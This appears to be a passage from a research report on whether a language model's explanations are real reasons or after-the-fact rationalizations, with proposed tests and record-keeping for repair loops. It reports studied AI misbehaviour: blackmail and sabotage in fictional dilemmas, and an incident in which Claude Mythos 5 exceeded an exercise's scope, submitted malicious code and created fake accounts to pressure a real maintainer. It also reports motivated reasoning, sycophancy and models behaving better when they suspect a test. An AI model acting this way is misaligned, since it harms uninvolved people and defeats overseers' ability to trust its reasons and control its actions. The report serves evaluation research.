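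On one set of questions, the share of influential hints that the simulator detected from the reasoning rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. The improvement carried over to kinds of hint that the training hadn't included. Instructing models to explain themselves faithfully worked much less well.

But the method has clear limits. Hase and Potts score the simulator from 0 to 100 by combining how often it detects a hint's influence with how often it avoids false alarms. Training raised this score from 34 to 72 in one model for hints in favour of an answer, but only from 53 to 57 for hints against one. When the second question was a more general variation, such as the same question about something else, the simulator's accuracy improved by only about two points. On two of the four sets of questions, even that gain came from changes in the model's answers rather than more informative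 reasoning. Training on hints didn't transfer to these general variations either.

The rewritten reasoning in step 4 is also an explanation written after the answer. Unlike a repaired explanation, it has to help the simulator correctly predict a different answer. The explanation in the beach case would fail this test.

### Teaching a model why

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied whether training on reasons changes what a model does. The study tested Anthropic's Claude models in fictional dilemmas where an AI system could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests.

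Training on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the model behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. The researchers then generated new responses with added instructions that told the model, for example, to think carefully about its role and oppose deception, and deleted these instructions before training. The new responses contained more ethical reasoning, and training on them reduced the rate to about 3%. Deleting the instructions resembles step 4 of STaR, but STaR's hint contains the answer, while these instructions contained general principles from which the model still had to work out what to do.

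The best training data looked quite unlike the test. It consisted of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice. This set reduced misbehaviour on the test as much as a set of test-like dilemmas 28 times its size. Training on advice also improved results on a broader audit more than training on test-like dilemmas did.

To produce the advice, Claude drafted a response and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%. This is the reverse of premise repair with a fixed verdict, because the principles stay fixed and the advice can change to fit them.

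These results are good evidence that training on reasons can affect behaviour in new situations, but they don't establish that the model acts on the particular reasons it gives. Kutasov and colleagues also found that documents about the constitution, combined with stories of AI systems behaving well, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Perhaps the training improves the model's character in general, and the stated principles are only part of how it does so. The researchers say they don't fully understand why their methods work.

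### Whether a rationalization can become a reason

A justification that rationalizes one verdict can become a genuine reason for a later one. Suppose a repair loop with a fixed verdict adds "Breaking a promise is wrong unless it was impossible to keep" to explain why Ana did wrong, and a developer trains a model on the result. The rule played no part in the original verdict. But if someone later asks the trained model about a builder who didn't turn up, it might condemn the builder because of that rule. This would resemble the useful kind of rationalization that Cushman describes in people.

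The evidence that this happens in models is mixed. After training on hinted rationales, STaR's model could solve more questions without a hint, which suggests that it had learned something useful from the rationales, though this may have been either the reasoning or just which answers go with which questions. Lee and colleagues' students became better at writing rationales for their verdicts but were, on average, less sensitive to the evidence they cited. Kutasov and colleagues found the clearest change in behaviour, but their training data started from principles, not from verdicts that needed defending.

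A researcher could test this with the surgeon who misses a promised lunch to save a life, which is wrong under the rule. Suppose the model excused the surgeon before training. If it condemns the surgeon afterwards, while a copy trained on the same verdicts without explanations still excuses the surgeon, the model has probably started to act on the rule. If it recites the rule about Ana but still excuses the surgeon, it has probably learned only to repeat the rule.

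The first result would be more faithful but morally worse, because most people think the surgeon did nothing wrong. A premise that a model wrote to justify a single verdict would now determine the verdicts in other cases, including ones where nobody had fixed the verdict or checked the premise.

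## Criteria for telling a reason from a rationalization

An explanation can justify a verdict without being faithful, or the reverse, so no single test can separate reasons from rationalizations. The six criteria below are this report's own synthesis, and nobody has yet tried them together on a working repair loop.

| Criterion | Bears on | Counts against the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Open verdict: the procedure could have returned another verdict, and sometimes does | Faithfulness | The verdict stays the same whatever the facts are |
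| 2. Opposite run: the same loop, with the same number of rounds, does worse for the opposite verdict | Justification | The opposite verdict does as well |
| 3. Blind acceptance: judges who don't know the verdict accept the premise | Justification | They reject it, or accept opposing premises as readily |
| 4. New cases: the premise covers new cases, and the model follows it there | Both | It covers none, gives wrong answers, or the model ignores it |
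| 5. Edit: removing or reversing the premise changes the verdict | Faithfulness | An irrelevant edit changes the verdict as often |
| 6. Late verdict: nobody can read the verdict from the model's activations before it writes its reasons | Faithfulness | A probe predicts the verdict from the start |

### Whether the verdict is justified

Running the loop for the opposite verdict is necessary because a bridging conditional can complete a proof for either verdict when the facts don't settle the question. A researcher might run the loop 20 times for "Ana did wrong" and 20 times for "Ana did nothing wrong", with the same model, round limit and screens for bad premises. Each verdict's score is the number of runs that end in a proof whose premises pass the screens.

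How much weight to give a gap between the two scores depends on how often the loop scores the right verdict higher on questions with known answers. Suppose the right verdict scores higher on 60 out of 100 such questions, the wrong one on 15, and they tie on 25. A reader who starts out undecided should then be 60 / 75, or 80%, confident in the higher-scoring verdict. If the figures were 40 and 35, the reader should be only 53% confident. Moral questions rarely have known answers, and a loop that does well on school science could do badly on them, so in Ana's case a gap would be weak evidence at best.

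A single explanation seldom shows how strong the other side is. On matters of opinion, *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) found that models tended to pick arguments that fitted their answer and often ignored opposing views. But models can argue the other side when asked. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) took 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the real judges had disagreed. Four models, acting as advocates, wrote 1,200 arguments, half for each side. Twenty judge set-ups, some using the same model with different reasoning settings, then decided the cases after reading one argument for each side.

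Each advocate argued for randomly chosen sides, so if the quality of the arguments made no difference, each should have won about half the time. But the stronger advocates typically won 58% to 71% of the time, depending on the judge, and the strongest beat the weakest from 63% to more than 90% of the time. If a researcher had a weaker model argue for the opposite verdict, or allowed it fewer rounds, the resulting gap could have nothing to do with the merits of the case.

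Using one model for both sides removes that problem, but the model may still argue one side better than the other. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) measured four models' views on subjective questions, many of them moral dilemmas. It kept the 145 questions on which every model's answer stayed the same when the question was reworded, and had the models argue both for and against their own views. The models were more persuasive when they defended the view they already had. So a model that tends to condemn Ana may find better premises for that verdict whether or not the verdict is right. Repeating the opposite run with several models that disagree about her would help.

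The choice of measure matters too. When another model compared the arguments directly, it rated those that went against a model's own view higher in quality, particularly in clarity and relevance. Both results come from debates that models judged, so they may not apply to premises in a proof.

A tie is also hard to interpret if the loop is bad at repair. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) asked models to explain away apparent contradictions. Most could write a coherent explanation, but they were only moderately good at writing one that also resolved the contradiction. A weak model might fail equally often for both verdicts even if one is clearly right.

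The blind-acceptance criterion is stricter. It requires a judge to accept the premise without knowing the verdict, because a judge who knows the verdict may approve a premise just because the proof needs it. VeriCoT showed its judge the step that each commonsense premise had to support, so the judge wasn't blind.

To blind the judges, the researcher would mix the premises for Ana's guilt with the premises the loop wrote in her defence and leave out both verdicts. Judges can assess a moral premise, such as "Breaking a promise is wrong unless it was impossible to keep", without knowing the story, but they need the story to assess a factual one, such as the claim that Ana could have sent the book back with someone else. The researcher could ask about the factual premises separately, before the judges learn that anyone is passing judgement on her.

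Tests should vary the order of the premises. Suttle and Lillis repeated the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, the most unequal pair of advocates, with the parties and their arguments in reverse order. This changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the judge.

The judges should also see some control premises. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) gave AI judges 96 wrong and 84 right answers to questions about images, along with explanations. Some explanations supported the answer in detail, while the controls were generic or belonged to another question. Using both right and wrong answers lets researchers distinguish a judge who recognises good answers from one who has only become more lenient. In Ana's case, the controls could be premises from unrelated cases, and the opposing premises would show whether a judge accepts everything.

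Technical premises need expert judges, because even blind judges can agree on something false. People who don't know US tax law might well accept that section 3306(c)(1) covers all agricultural labour. AI judges may share the mistakes of the model that wrote the premise, particularly if they were trained on similar texts.

### Whether the explanation says why the model gave the verdict

If a loop can't change its verdict, its search for premises is not evidence of how the model reached that verdict. To apply the open-verdict criterion, a researcher therefore first checks which verdicts the procedure allows. Logic-Explainer would fail this check in Ana's case because every verdict it can give is a kind of wrongdoing. The researcher then runs the procedure on pairs of cases that differ in a fact the premise makes decisive, such as whether Ana could have returned the book by Friday. If the verdict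 never changes, that counts against the explanation.

A verdict can also change for bad reasons. GPT-5-nano, judging at its lowest reasoning setting, picked a different winner in 58% of trials when Suttle and Lillis reversed the order. Its verdicts were open to change, but the merits of the case often didn't decide them.

Other models may defer to the user. Suttle and Lillis had Claude Sonnet 4.5 decide cases without arguments, then showed it an argument for the other side. At its higher reasoning setting, the model changed its decision in 11% of trials when it saw only the argument, but in 55% when the argument came as the user's reply to its earlier answer. They attribute the difference to sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An open verdict is therefore good evidence only if it changes with the facts the explanation cites. Conversely, some verdicts never change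 because they are obviously right.

For the edit criterion, the researcher applies the edit test to a single premise by removing or reversing it. Han and colleagues count only cases in which the inserted reasoning supports the opposite side from the model's own reasoning, since otherwise an unchanged answer could mean that the model either followed the inserted reasoning or ignored it.

The test also needs control edits, as *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) demonstrates. Llama-3.1-8B had to choose among six films to answer a question about which film's director died later. Its stated reason for rejecting *The Hole in the Wall* was that the film's profile didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence to the profile saying that the director died in 2010, the model switched to that film. Adding an irrelevant sentence of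 similar length didn't change its answer, so in this instance the stated reason did affect the choice.

The overall results were less clear. In one of three experiments, with 387 items, supplying the missing fact changed more of the models' choices than adding an irrelevant sentence did (odds ratio about 3.6). The other two experiments didn't establish this difference. The strongest result was that an irrelevant sentence changed more choices when Rastogi added it to the profile the model had rejected by name than to one the model hadn't mentioned. An edit can therefore change an answer because of where it appears, regardless of what it says. In about 32% of the specific complaints, the profile did contain the fact that the model said was missing.

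If reversing the premise about promises changes the verdict on Ana, the researcher should check whether an irrelevant sentence in the same place changes it as often. The researcher should also check the prompt's instructions. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* uses a prompt with the instruction to choose the best answer "based on the explanation", so if changing the explanation changes the answer, the model may only be following that instruction.

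The late-verdict criterion applies only when the model writes its reasons before its verdict, because otherwise the verdict is already in the text. If a probe can predict the verdict before the model starts writing, that counts against the explanation, especially if reversing the signal also changes the verdict. But the model may still have reached an early verdict on the stated grounds. A late verdict doesn't prove the explanation is faithful either, since the probe may have missed an earlier one, or the user's opinion may have swayed the model near the end.

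### Whether the model follows the premise elsewhere

The new-cases criterion combines the philosophers' demand that a hypothesis be independently testable with the idea that a faithful explanation should help predict behaviour. The researcher writes several cases where the premise clearly implies a verdict, such as the builder who doesn't turn up and the surgeon who misses lunch. People give the right verdict in each case to test whether the premise is any good, and the model judges the same cases in separate conversations to test whether it uses the premise.

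Someone who knows only that the model condemned Ana might still guess that it will condemn the builder, so a correct prediction doesn't show that the explanation helped. Simulatability gain therefore compares predictions made with and without the explanation. Hase and Potts call a model's reasoning "actively harmful" when the predictor answers incorrectly with the reasoning but correctly without it. A premise that often has this effect misleads people about the model, even if it justifies the verdict well.

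Asking a model about new cases may not be enough, because its actions can differ from its answers. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise against a simulated network, with internet access and its usual cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

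*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed this case in a simulation. On long tasks, the model works from a summary of its earlier progress. The researchers inserted up to 16 pieces of information into this summary, all suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise or that the model was on the real internet. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer and the attack.

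With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet it continued the attack in all 25 runs that included all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK, it continued in 3 of 25. Six of the seven models in the main comparison, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, frequently attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm.

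Suppose Mythos 5 had refused some other request on the grounds that harming uninvolved people is wrong. Someone who tested that premise by asking the model about the maintainer would have concluded that the model follows it, but would have concluded the opposite after watching it work. The new cases should therefore include tasks where the model has to act, in conditions like those where people will rely on it.

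This test can mislead. Its results depend on how the question is worded. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked whether the maintainer was real, only three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions. Models may also behave better when they suspect a test. In a broader set of simulated exercises, newer Claude models attacked much less often than Mythos 5, but they also mentioned more often that they might be in an alignment evaluation. The researchers couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment.

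Another complication is that an attack is compatible with the premise about harming people if the model's reasoning treats the maintainer as simulated. Mythos 5's reasoning often did this, and some of its arguments resemble premise repair. One argument was that the exercise had to be solvable and no other route was open, so its designers must control the maintainer's account. This assumes that the attack was part of the exercise, which was the point in question. Another argument relied on the project containing a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human developers keep such a file.

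Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave about the maintainer, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this evidence of "motivated reasoning", since random errors should sometimes have supported the opposite conclusion. Mythos 5 used such arguments more than the other models did. A similar check would work for Ana's story. If a model fills gaps in many versions of it, and the facts it adds nearly always favour its own verdict, it has probably chosen them to suit that verdict.

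### Two premises about Ana

Suppose a model judges that Ana did wrong, and one run of a repair loop ends with the general premise from the earlier comparison, that breaking a promise is wrong unless it was impossible to keep. Another run ends with the tailor-made premise, which applies only to someone who does exactly what Ana did.

All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Criterion | General premise | Tailor-made premise |
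|---|---|---|
| Open verdict | The model clears Ana in 16 of 20 versions where she couldn't have kept the promise | The model still condemns Ana in 19 of 20 versions where she returns the book on Tuesday |
| Opposite run | 13 of 20 runs succeed for the verdict and 11 of 20 against it, using only general premises | 20 of 20 succeed for each verdict, using tailor-made premises |
| Blind acceptance | 8 of 20 judges accept it | Judges can't assess it blind |
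| New cases | It covers all 10; people agree with it in 6, and the model in 5 | It covers none of the 10 |
| Edit | Reversing it changes the verdict in 12 of 20 runs; an irrelevant edit does so in 3 | Reversing it changes the verdict in 19 of 20 runs; an irrelevant edit does so in 3 |
| Late verdict | A probe predicts the verdict 96% of the time | The same, since the verdict is the same |

The general premise does little to justify the verdict. Most judges reject it, perhaps because they can think of people like the surgeon. The difference between 13 and 11 could also easily be due to chance.

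The premise works better as an account of the model's behaviour. The verdict usually changes when keeping the promise becomes impossible, and reversing the premise has a much larger effect than an irrelevant edit. But the model's verdicts match the premise in only half the new cases, so other excuses probably change its verdict too. A researcher could add an exception for promises whose burden far outweighs their value, then test the new version on fresh cases. This would also be a repair, but it would aim to describe the model's behaviour instead of completing a proof.

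The tailor-made premise gets the best score on the edit test only because its reversed version states the answer. Judges can't assess it blind because it contains the whole story along with the verdict. Asking whether they accept it amounts to asking whether Ana did wrong, so if 12 of 20 people condemn her, about 12 of 20 will accept the premise. The details it lists also seem to have little effect on the model's answer, since changing Monday to Tuesday makes almost no difference. Counting how many criteria a premise passes would give this one undeserved credit for the edit test.

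### Hard cases

Some verdicts have more than one sufficient reason. Suppose Ana also lied to the owner on Friday by saying she had already posted the book. Either the lie or the broken promise might be enough for a model to condemn her. If so, removing only one of them leaves the verdict unchanged, and the researcher could wrongly conclude from the edit test that the removed reason was irrelevant. The model clears Ana only when both are gone, so the researcher has to test them together.

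The number of tests grows quickly with the number of possible influences. Five influences have 2⁵, or 32, combinations, and each must be tested several times. The researcher also has to know which influences to include. If the user's opinion is enough by itself to produce a verdict against Ana, testing only the lie and the promise won't reveal that.

Sometimes a model or a person gets the answer right at once and works out the reason later. Native speakers of English hear that "a big red ball" is right and "a red big ball" is odd, but many can't say why until someone tells them that size usually comes before colour. Although they give this rule only after making the judgement, it isn't a rationalization, because it correctly describes what they were responding to.

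A model that judges Ana instantly and explains itself afterwards would fail the late-verdict test in the same way. The new-cases test is the best way to check whether its explanation is faithful. English speakers apply the same adjective order to "a small green box", a phrase they may never have heard before. Similarly, if the model's instant verdicts on new broken promises also follow its stated rule, the explanation is probably faithful even though it came late. An early verdict should therefore prompt further tests, since it isn't enough to show that the explanation is a rationalization.

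The hardest case is a model that adopts its own rationalization. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) suggests that a model can learn more than the wording of such text. After training, small models changed in, for example, how often they stopped after being told they were wrong and how large a share they claimed in negotiations. Training on a repaired explanation might similarly make its rule a real reason for later verdicts, though not for the original one.

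A researcher who tested the trained model on new cases would find that it follows the rule, and might wrongly infer that it always had. To avoid this mistake, the researcher has to test the version of the model that gave the original verdict.

The same thing can happen within a single conversation, because the premise stays in the model's context. Each new case therefore needs a new conversation without the explanation.

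### What a repair system should record and report

Nobody can run most of these tests afterwards if the system keeps only the finished proof. It should also record:

- who or what supplied the verdict, which other verdicts the procedure allowed, and whether the verdict changed along the way;
- the exact version of the model, the full prompt and any opinion the user expressed;
- the model's explanation before the first repair, in case the loop deletes an honest reason;
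- the source of each premise and the round in which it entered, along with the failed step that prompted it;
- the premises that the system rejected or dropped, and why;
- the formulas the verifier used, with a literal translation back into English;
- the number of rounds, and the results of the same number of rounds for the opposite verdict.

Most of this requires only storage, but the opposite run roughly doubles the computation. A developer could do that run for every important verdict and for a random sample of the rest. Blind judging, new cases and edits take more work, so a developer could reasonably use them on samples and repeat them whenever the model changes. Probes need access to the model's activations, so for a closed model the developer usually has to run them.

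Readers need only a few of these details, but they need them next to the proof. For the general premise about Ana, and with the same invented numbers, a useful note might read:

> The model gave its verdict before it wrote these premises. The verifier confirmed that the premises entail the verdict but did not check whether the premises are true. The system found acceptable premises for this verdict in 13 of 20 attempts and for the opposite verdict in 11 of 20. The model followed the rule above in five of ten other cases of broken promises.

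If the developer has tested only whether the proof is valid, the note should call the proof an argument for the verdict and state that nobody has checked whether it is the model's reason. A bank that sends such a proof to a rejected loan applicant should include that statement too.
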